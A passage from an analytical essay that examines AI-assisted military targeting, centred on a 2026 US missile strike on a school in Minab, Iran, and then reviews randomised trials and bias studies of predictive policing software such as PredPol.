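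There is better evidence on speed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, which fits both Kochavi's boast and the officers' accounts. Without Lavender the army could hardly have listed tens of thousands of junior militants within weeks, so the software probably did lead to more strikes on homes. But an army without such a list might have bombed on weaker intelligence. B. trusted the "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing whether that trust was justified would require comparing Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working by hand, and the army has published neither.

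## The missile strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials have described much of it to reporters, so outsiders can trace the target's history back more than a decade. In Gaza, by contrast, no published record connects a particular bombed house with the software that may have proposed it as a target.

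### An entry nobody corrected

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the base. By 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that a clinic on the same land got its own wall between 2022 and 2023.

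In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

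The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both systems, had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). Just before the war, analysts had to update thousands of records quickly, and they started with moving targets and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed sites were a lower priority, and the entry for the Minab base still relied on information more than ten years old. This order makes sense for a military worried about missile launchers, but it is risky for civilians, because a crew chasing a vehicle has to look at it before firing, while planners can send a missile to a fixed site based on the record alone.

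Automatic alerts in the target system marked some of the intelligence as years out of date and in need of checking. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM) then created the strike coordinates from the DIA's old information.

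The imagery was reportedly seven years old. A newer picture would have helped, since one from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. But the school's fence was there by 2016, so an image from 2019 would have shown it, though it might not have shown the clinic's wall. Reviewers probably missed the fence because they had no earlier picture for comparison, and a building beside a naval base looks much like one inside it.

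### The strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a school day, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the explosions. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered standing in the yard with a preschool class at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. The teacher said a second missile followed less than a minute later.

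Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead after months of matching names, ages and family relations. They included 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 members of the school's staff. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, a number that Iran's football team wore on pins at the World Cup. In April the county prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 after DNA tests on unrecognisable remains. The prosecutor had no obvious reason to lower a number that was useful to the government, and the new figure is within one of Airwars's independent count. The toll is unusually firm compared with Raqqa's, where counts differed nine-fold.

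The missiles appear to have gone where the planners aimed them. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. That pattern makes a stray missile a poor explanation for the hit on the school. At least one of the weapons was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that steers itself to a chosen point, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. President Trump has suggested that Iran might have had Tomahawks, and later that images of missile fragments might be "AI generated", but has offered no evidence for either. The military's first damage reviews, which analysts finished within a week, pointed to an American strike.

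At the start of September, in the same war, an American glide bomb aimed at a tower complex hit a wedding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that guided weapons almost always strike their intended targets, and that nobody could yet explain this miss. Better guidance might have prevented this accident, unlike the strike at Minab, where a less reliable missile might have spared the children.

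The Minab strike also shows that a low error rate does not guarantee low harm. American forces reportedly hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. If the school was the only wrong one, 99.9 percent of the targets were correct, and m, the share of wrong targets in the formula for total harm, was 0.001. The school strike alone would still have added an average of about 0.16 civilian deaths per target. That is within the US government's range of 0.14 to 0.25 civilian deaths per drone strike under Obama. The true share of wrong targets may well have been higher, because other records had the same warnings.

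### Maven and the pace of the first days

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. Shabibi recounts that Google, the first major technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over its role, and that Palantir replaced it. The name Maven now refers both to a set of algorithms that detect objects in images and video, and to Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that gathers satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one place.

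*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military personnel plan strikes in the Maven Smart System by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The program can suggest targets, rank them and propose the fuel and munitions. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, summarises documents for it. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

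In 2024, Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Bloomberg. The military appears to have published no newer figures. Neither figure measures the task at Minab, which was to notice that a building had changed its use. Software could have correctly labelled the school a building without detecting that change.

Speed is more relevant. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and more than twice Israel's average of about 430 a day in the first weeks in Gaza. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, as saying that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". Software does not account for all of this pace, because planners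 had compiled many of the targets long before the war. A letter from Sen. Tim Kaine's office (2026) to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, concerns these "preselected lists".

### The dispute over the AI's part

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the critics who were already blaming AI two weeks after the strike were wrong. The Minab compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning planners had chosen it in advance, and it had probably been on a list that CENTCOM had maintained for decades. AI tools mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. People had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

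The officials also said that people carry out the final review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers see something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images pixel by pixel. So the software that was best at detecting a new wall would normally have examined the site only after a person had noticed something odd.

In September Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the investigators found a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI systems. Some coverage went further. The headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike,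 but the article's summary lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing factors.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's recent emphasis on protecting civilians to the trouble it expects in a divided Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and admitted he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026).

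The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The false information came from people and was in the database years before anyone connected a language model to Maven, so the AI could have contributed only by changing what people did with that information. It may have proposed the building, made an old entry look recently confirmed, or let commanders attack more of the targets on the list.

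The last possibility deserves more attention. If a slower process had limited the first day to 200 targets, planners would have had to leave most of the list for later, and a provincial naval base that the DIA had long neglected might not have been among the 200. Minab would then be a case of m rising with N, the number of strikes. But Trump had made Iran's navy a leading target of the war, so the base could have been near the top of even a short list. The unreleased investigation presumably contains the information needed to settle this, including whether Maven recommended the building or only displayed an entry that people had already approved.

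#### The cuts to civilian protection staff

Others blame Hegseth, who sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress had ordered the Pentagon in late 2022 to set up this office to reduce harm to civilians. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped it from updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites. According to Harici, CENTCOM went from ten civilian harm specialists to one. ProPublica reports that the administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

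It is probably too strong to call the bombing a natural result of these changes, as one former Pentagon official did. The error dated from at least 2016, and the center had not found it in the roughly two years it existed before Hegseth arrived. Bryant says staff knew even then that the lists were out of date. But the center was repairing the lists when the cuts came, and a correct no-strike entry would have been one of the few safeguards that did not depend on the bad record. The looser rules on force may have mattered as much, because harm also changed with the rules in Somalia and Afghanistan.

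### The unreleased findings and the law

The Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month. After Minab, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, and CENTCOM kept it for further review. Hegseth said in the summer that the Pentagon would publish the findings "when the appropriate time is right". It had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

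Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered a full review of all the intelligence behind the strike. This review, usually done by the DIA, is the third of three stages in which the military normally assesses a notable strike. A US official said that the independent investigation had replaced it. The sources suspected that it was not ordered because a third-stage DIA review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. CENTCOM also let only a few officers see what it had learned from interviews with the people involved in the strike, although commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the findings.

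This secrecy weakens public accountability, and it can also keep militaries from learning from their mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski describe how, in January 2011, CNA saw that several types of operation in Afghanistan had begun to harm civilians more often and told the coalition's headquarters why. The headquarters changed how it operated, and the rates came back down. In Iraq, American troops who fired on cars at checkpoints and from convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Commanders saw the figures and changed their procedures, and casualties of this kind fell sharply. Both corrections depended on people in the field learning quickly what had gone wrong.

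The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran examined the Minab strike and another American strike that day. It concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Rona (2026) in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is more critical of the mission's analysis.

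A state breaks the law of war if its forces fail, even through carelessness, to do what is feasible to check that a target is military. But convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or, on some views, recklessness. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence was itself a violation, since American forces were able to get that intelligence. The legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum consider whether the strike broke the law in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), and American accountability for it in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026).

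On the facts reported so far, a breach of the duty to check seems hard to deny. The bypassed warnings matter most for the second kind of fault, because an officer who sees a warning that a record is bad and approves the strike anyway is closer to recklessness than one who mistakenly trusts the record. The missile's accuracy is not a defence in either case.

### Whether more AI would have prevented it

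Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can take in far more information than a team of analysts. An internet search would have been enough to identify the school, which had a website and had been visible online for years. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

#### Checking targets against public maps

Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to review. The main advantage is that this check's mistakes would be independent of the military's. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of catching a wrong entry. If they work from separate evidence, all five miss it about once in 3,000 times. If they all rely on the same database, they count as little more than one reviewer, like the overlapping observations of the driver in Kabul,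 and the error gets through about one time in five. People reviewed the Minab building repeatedly, but most of them seem to have relied on the same false entry.

The check would also produce false alarms. Suppose a list of 3,000 targets includes ten that are now civilian, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would receive about 160 flags, of which only 6 percent would be right. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take ten people a day, a small burden compared with what happened at Minab.

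This check would also be easier to act on than the warnings that commanders bypassed. A warning that a record is old could apply to a large part of the target list, and obeying it might have meant postponing much of the opening attack. A "possible school" flag applies to a few sites and is much harder to dismiss. But an enemy that knows about the check can label its bases as schools, so the software should send flagged sites to an analyst instead of deleting them.

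There would then have to be analysts to send it to. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that it was already hard to find people for the work in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

#### The CNA proposals

Lewis and Ilachinski argue more broadly that militaries should build AI specifically to protect civilians. CNA's method came from studying friendly fire, in which forces hit their own side. Its analysts reconstructed each incident from records and looked for recurring causes. In one case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot attached correct information about a threat to the wrong location, causing both friendly and civilian casualties. Planners made a similar error at Minab, though over a longer period,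 when they attached information about a real naval base to a building that was no longer part of it.

The pair used CNA's set of civilian harm incidents to build a framework of the ways attacks harm civilians, then looked for points where software could help prevent that harm. They suggest four functions as starting points. None was designed with Minab in mind, so the strike is a fair test of them.

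| Function | Intended use | Likely effect at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for people entering the target area | Warn a crew that is fixed on its target | Small, because it needs live video of the site, and people moving around a supposed naval base would not look unusual |
| Detect changes since the estimate of civilian harm | Compare the planners' imagery with newer pictures | Uncertain, because it depends on the date of the older picture |
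| Detect a mix-up between targets | Notice that a crew is now following a different vehicle | None, because the building did not move |
| Recognise protected symbols | Spot a red cross or red crescent that people missed | None for the school unless it displayed one, and perhaps some for the clinic |

The second function comes closest. If the software had compared a 2013 image with a recent one, it could have shown the fence, the new entrance and the playground. If it had started from the imagery planners reportedly used, from about 2019, the fence would have been in both images and the software would not have flagged it. It might still have flagged the clinic's wall, and a person looking into that could have found the school. A tool like this would have to look for changes since someone last confirmed the target's purpose, not just since the last photograph.

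The other three fit poorly because CNA's research drew largely on incidents from counterinsurgency, where troops misread people and vehicles in front of them. The Minab strike came in a different kind of war, in which a military attacks thousands of fixed sites from a list. Experience in Afghanistan also suggests that forces tend to protect civilians only in the situations their instructions cover. Commanders there told forces to take more care with air strikes on compounds, and they did, but some crews kept bombing gatherings of people in the open until new guidance covered those too. Similarly, software that checks only for schools could miss a clinic.

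Lewis and Ilachinski write that militaries bought guided weapons to hit targets more effectively. The pair had not seen any military choose equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and they write that whether this changes is "a matter of will".

#### Fixes that need no AI

The most direct remedy is to connect the databases. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the target entry, whoever prepared the strike could have read that the building had changed. When the Los Angeles Times reported on the failure, at least two intelligence databases were still not connected to the official one. But officers could still ignore a note they received, and at Minab they had already chosen to bypass warnings.

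Current American doctrine has the same gap. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM used the process.

A stricter system would refuse to release coordinates for a fixed site until an analyst had confirmed its current use within, say, the past year, and would record the name of anyone who overrode the block. This would have stopped the Minab strike if the analyst had looked properly. The attackers would also have had fewer targets on the first day, so commanders would have resisted it. But they would have lost little by waiting to strike fixed sites that posed no immediate threat, since the naval base at Minab had been there for more than a decade and would have stayed where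 it was.

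## Predicting where crime will happen

Randomised trials are hardly possible in war, but police in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia have run them on software that forecasts where crime will happen. The claim is that this software picks the right streets more precisely than people do, so the same number of officers prevents more crime.

Police knew that crime clusters long before they had forecasting software. Hot-spot policing sends officers to the small places where crime concentrates, which analysts usually find by mapping past crimes. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this approach, and crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised trials, but statistically significant. Neighbouring streets tended to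 benefit too, which counts against the worry that offenders simply move around the corner. Forecasting software therefore has to improve on patrols guided by a map of past crimes, not just on random patrols.

### The aftershock model

PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software divides a city into squares about 150 metres (500 feet) across and uses the type, place and time of each reported crime to score every square. Before a shift, officers get a map of the highest-scoring squares, where they spend any spare time during the shift.

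The scoring model comes from the study of earthquakes. After a large earthquake, aftershocks are more likely for a while. Burglary behaves a little like this, because the same burglars return or because whatever made the street an easy target has not changed. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the risk in one square as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

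Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in a square at time t, and μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum covers earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. So today's risk is the usual risk plus a fading boost for each recent crime. In this version, a crime raises the risk only in its own square.

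As an invented example, suppose a square has one crime every 50 days, so μ is 0.02 a day, and θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the boost is about 0.018, which nearly doubles the risk. After 30 days it has shrunk to 0.001. A square with a background rate of 0.05 would rank higher the whole time.

The software has no data on which crimes are aftershocks. It starts with a guess at the three numbers and uses them to calculate, for each crime, the probability that an earlier one triggered it. It then re-estimates the numbers from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

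### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested both accuracy and the effect on crime. For accuracy, an analyst and the algorithm each chose 20 squares per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes in squares that officers had not been sent to patrol.

| Area | Share of land in the chosen squares | Crimes caught by random squares | By the analyst | By the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
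| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.32% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task, mostly researching known offenders. Kent officers never received the maps, so the test there could not measure any effect on crime.

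The algorithm's advantage may have had little to do with aftershocks and come largely from sticking with places that had high crime all year. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97 percent of its squares were the same the next day and 62 percent were the same a month later. For the analyst, who followed the most recent crimes, the figures were 27 percent and 3 percent. Even a simple map of the past seven days caught more crime there than the analyst did, at 2.9 percent. Comparing the algorithm with a map of the past year would have tested this explanation, but the researchers used only maps of the past three and seven days.

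The researchers tested the effect on crime in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, over 510 test days in total. Each day a random number decided whether officers got patrol squares chosen by the algorithm or by the analyst. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The researchers compared the number of crimes in a division each day with the minutes officers had spent in the squares. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent. On analyst days, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

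The 7.4 percent figure became the best evidence for PredPol, but it is relative to having no patrols in the squares. Compared with the analysts' patrols, the estimated gain is about two fewer crimes a week, or 4 percent. That gain is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Another problem is that officers were given maps at random, but their patrol time was not randomized. They went to the squares when they had no calls to answer. On a day with a lot of crime they would have had less time to spare, so patrol time could fall as crime rose even if the patrols prevented nothing.

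A simpler comparison of crime on algorithm days and analyst days, using figures from the paper's tables, avoids this problem. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Across the three divisions, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days. Random variation alone would typically move that figure by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a 4 percent benefit remains possible, but the trial provides very little support for one.

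Two of the seven researchers had co-founded PredPol and three sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the researchers published the counts others need to check them. But no independent researchers have repeated the trial.

### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to predict property crime from past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. Its maps coloured a 400-foot square orange if the estimated chance of a property crime there in the next month was 40 to 60 percent, and red if it was higher. In 2012 the department randomly chose three of six districts to get these maps. The other three got ordinary maps of recent crimes, and both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. This trial comes closer than any other to testing the forecast itself.

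In their 2014 evaluation for RAND, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups. Property crime fell from the year before in both, by 16 more crimes in the forecast group. The standard error was 54 crimes, and the averages ranged from about 300 to 360. The trial could have reliably told the effect of forecast maps from chance only if they had cut crime by roughly 30 percent or more, which hardly anyone expects.

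The three forecast districts also used the maps differently. In two of them, under one commander, pairs of officers patrolled the coloured squares without answering other calls, stopped people for minor offences and questioned neighbours after a burglary. Property crime there fell 35 percent in the first four months compared with the control districts. In the third district, officers also had to answer calls, and crime didn't change significantly. The researchers warn that these comparisons are exploratory. If the 35 percent fall was real, the extra police work probably caused it, since all three districts had the same kind of forecasts. The gains disappeared as officers' hours on the programme fell by more than 60 percent over the trial.

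RAND staff who rode along with the patrols heard officers looking at a new map say they already knew where the hot spots were. The coloured squares on the maps barely changed from month to month.

### Philadelphia and the problem of small numbers

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked what police should do with a forecast once they have it. They used HunchLab, a program that combines past crimes with information such as the location of schools and bus stops. Twenty police districts each got one of four arrangements by lot, with five districts in each group:

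- ordinary policing, with no access to the software
- a briefing at the start of each shift about the day's three forecast squares
- the briefing plus a marked police car that did little except patrol the squares
- the briefing plus an unmarked car

The researchers ran the experiment for three months on property crime and another three on violent crime. In the districts with marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31 percent lower than in the control districts, but the uncertainty ranges from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. Briefings and unmarked cars made no noticeable difference.

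The trial had too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect. In three months, the squares and their surroundings in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes, ranging from 8 to 22 per district with an average of about 14. A 31 percent fall is therefore about four crimes per district, while the control districts differed from each other by as many as 14. By a rough calculation from these counts, a trial would need about 25 districts in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall, but Philadelphia has only 22 districts. Violent crime was even harder to study, with only 24 cases across the five control districts.

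Forecasting makes this problem worse because smaller squares and shorter time windows contain less crime, so researchers need larger trials. On about 40 percent of shifts in the control districts, no property crime was reported anywhere in the district, so the software had nothing to predict. The researchers also put HunchLab at a disadvantage by making it name three squares in every district, however quiet. It shuffled the squares slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

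At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe put the reduction at about three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. Even if the effect was real, a department would have to decide whether three crimes are worth a full-time car. The trial also cannot show that HunchLab contributed anything, because the control districts had no extra car, and a marked car patrolling squares chosen from a paper map might have done equally well.

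### What Plainfield's hit rate shows

The most damaging figure about PredPol came from The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology. Its journalists analysed forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000. Testing forecasts is normally difficult because a patrol that deters a burglary makes a correct forecast look wrong. This was not a problem in Plainfield because officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 forecast squares, apparently by coincidence, and the journalists excluded those.

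That left 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018. A forecast counted as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type in that square during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a percent, were correct. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

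These numbers look worse than they are because the city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, about one a day, while the software issued 80 forecasts a day. Even if each crime had matched one forecast, the hit rate would have been only 1.4 percent. Medical alerts have the same base rate problem. In the Los Angeles accuracy test, 46 crimes occurred in the algorithm's 4,680 squares in Southwest division, a hit rate of about 1 percent, even though any of three types of crime counted as a hit.

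The journalists also found that the software had anticipated 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent. That is twice the algorithm's share in Southwest Los Angeles, but the share depends on how much of the city the squares cover. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) judges the forecasts only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It doesn't report what share of crimes random squares would have caught, so it is hard to say how the 10 percent compares with chance.

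Neither measure shows whether a patrol would have been useful. Plainfield officers who visited a square stayed for about 20 minutes, or 3 percent of a shift. At a hit rate of 0.6 percent, about one visit in 6,000 would coincide with a robbery or serious assault. The forecasts were therefore practically useless for catching robbers in the act. They could help only by deterring crime, and for deterrence a square's risk matters only relative to the risk elsewhere. A square with a 1 percent chance of a burglary is a good place to park a police car if most squares have a 0.1 percent chance.

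Captain David Guarino said the Plainfield department had hardly used the software, if at all, and had dropped it. If so, it could have done little to prevent crime or to harm anyone on the street. The first year's subscription cost $20,500. Geolitica's website still carried a testimonial from a former Plainfield sergeant who described training more than 100 officers to patrol the squares.

### What the algorithm adds

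*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee and colleagues, 2024), the largest review of the field, found 161 studies. Of these, 155 used only past data. The other six tested the approach in real policing, and only three of them checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The six include the studies in Shreveport and Philadelphia but not the Los Angeles trial.

Even this short list overstates the evidence for forecasting software. According to the table Lee presented at the National Academies workshop, one of the six studies was about traffic crashes. Another dates from 2008, before PredPol existed, and relied on emergency calls and officers' opinions. Lee thinks the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about the technology.

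Nobody has shown that forecasting software prevents more crime than a good map of past crime. The accuracy tests suggest that it can choose squares somewhat better than a busy analyst, and it saves the analyst's time. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there believed they could make similar predictions from experience. If ordinary hot-spot policing cuts crime a little, a slightly better choice of hot spots may cut it only a little more, and three trials of this size were unlikely to detect the difference.

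Software might add more by explaining why a place is dangerous, which can lead to remedies that don't involve police stops. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, identifies features of the landscape associated with crime. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

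### Harm to the people who live there

All three trials measured crime, but none reported how many innocent people officers stopped, searched or frightened in the forecast squares. The Los Angeles researchers decided that keeping detailed logs of what officers did was not feasible. Patrols can harm residents, and most forecast squares have no crime during the shift. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper by two of PredPol's founders, called it "destructive" to predict crimes in places where they don't occur, because bad things can happen when police arrive. A study cited by The Markup found that Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped became more distressed and later committed more offences.

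Police may be able to get the benefit without most of this harm. If a visible car deters offenders, as the Philadelphia results tentatively suggest, officers don't need to stop anybody. In Shreveport, by contrast, officers used the squares to decide where to look for people to stop.

#### How a feedback loop works

Critics worry most about software that learns from police activity. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues prove mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that such a system can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

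Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and the patrol discovers a crime on one day in ten wherever it goes. Police used to spend more time in A, so the records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. If the software always picks the district with more recorded crime, it sends the patrol to A every day. After 1,000 days, the records show 160 crimes in A and 40 in B. A now looks four times as dangerous as B, but only because the police spent more time there.

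A gentler rule divides patrols between the districts in proportion to their recorded crime. On average A then keeps 60 percent of the patrols indefinitely, so the software never corrects the original mistake. If A really has a fifth more crime than B, the rule also exaggerates the difference. Matching patrols to the crime rates would give A 55 percent of them. Under this rule, if each district starts with 50 recorded crimes, A's share rises to about 60 percent by the time its record reaches 500, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent. This drift is slow, but PredPol's method of choosing the top 20 squares is closer to the first rule than to the second.

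Ensign and colleagues show that changing the software's input data can prevent the loop, by giving discovered crimes less weight the more often police were sent to the area. If A gets 80 percent of patrols and B gets 20 percent, a crime that officers discover in A should count a quarter as much as one they discover in B. The records then reflect the crime rates again, as long as police sometimes patrol B.

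The loop is strongest for offences that the police themselves discover, such as drug possession. It is weaker for burglary and car theft, because victims report those whether or not a patrol was nearby. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it entirely.

#### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

In the best-known study of bias in predictive policing, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-arrest records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm like PredPol's. The simulated patrols concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods because past enforcement had concentrated there, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The simulation is a convincing argument against training software on drug arrests. It is weaker evidence about PredPol as police used it, because tools of that kind used calls and crime reports, not arrests, according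 to the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, who spoke at a National Academies workshop.

Crime reports have their own bias. A 2012 federal report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to go to the police than white and richer ones. Forecasts based on crime reports would therefore overstate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino areas. Some of that pattern probably reflects where victims live, but residents of those areas get the extra patrols whatever the cause.

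In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed arrests from the randomised trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the share of arrests by racial or ethnic group. There were more arrests in the algorithm's squares, but not more than the higher crime there would explain. Brantingham and Mohler are the two PredPol founders from the original trial. The result suggests that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal than human analysts did, but it can't show whether the analysts' patrols were already unfair, and it doesn't cover stops that ended without an arrest.

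The Markup's own comparison points the same way. In 11 departments that shared their records, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Defenders can take this as a sign that PredPol did not cause waves of arrests, but it may equally mean that officers ignored it, as in Plainfield. In *Predictive Policing*, Meijer and Wessels (2019) reviewed the earlier literature and found little empirical support for the claimed benefits and none for the claimed drawbacks. The lack of evidence for drawbacks probably reflects what researchers had measured more than what happened on the street.

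### Forecasting after PredPol

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general concluded that there was too little data to show it had reduced crime. That same year Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The company, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and had already bought HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

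Police still use crime forecasts, although speakers at the National Academies workshop said that the term "predictive policing" had largely gone out of use. The R Street Institute describes forecasts as one feature of larger police products that also include live camera feeds and face recognition. The European Union's ban, in force since February 2025, covers forecasts that profile individuals, like Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence, but largely leaves out maps of places.

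Bundling makes independent testing harder because a department that buys a whole suite can't easily switch off the forecasts on random days. The Markup could check Plainfield's forecasts only because the company had left them on an unprotected server, which is no longer public.

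## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

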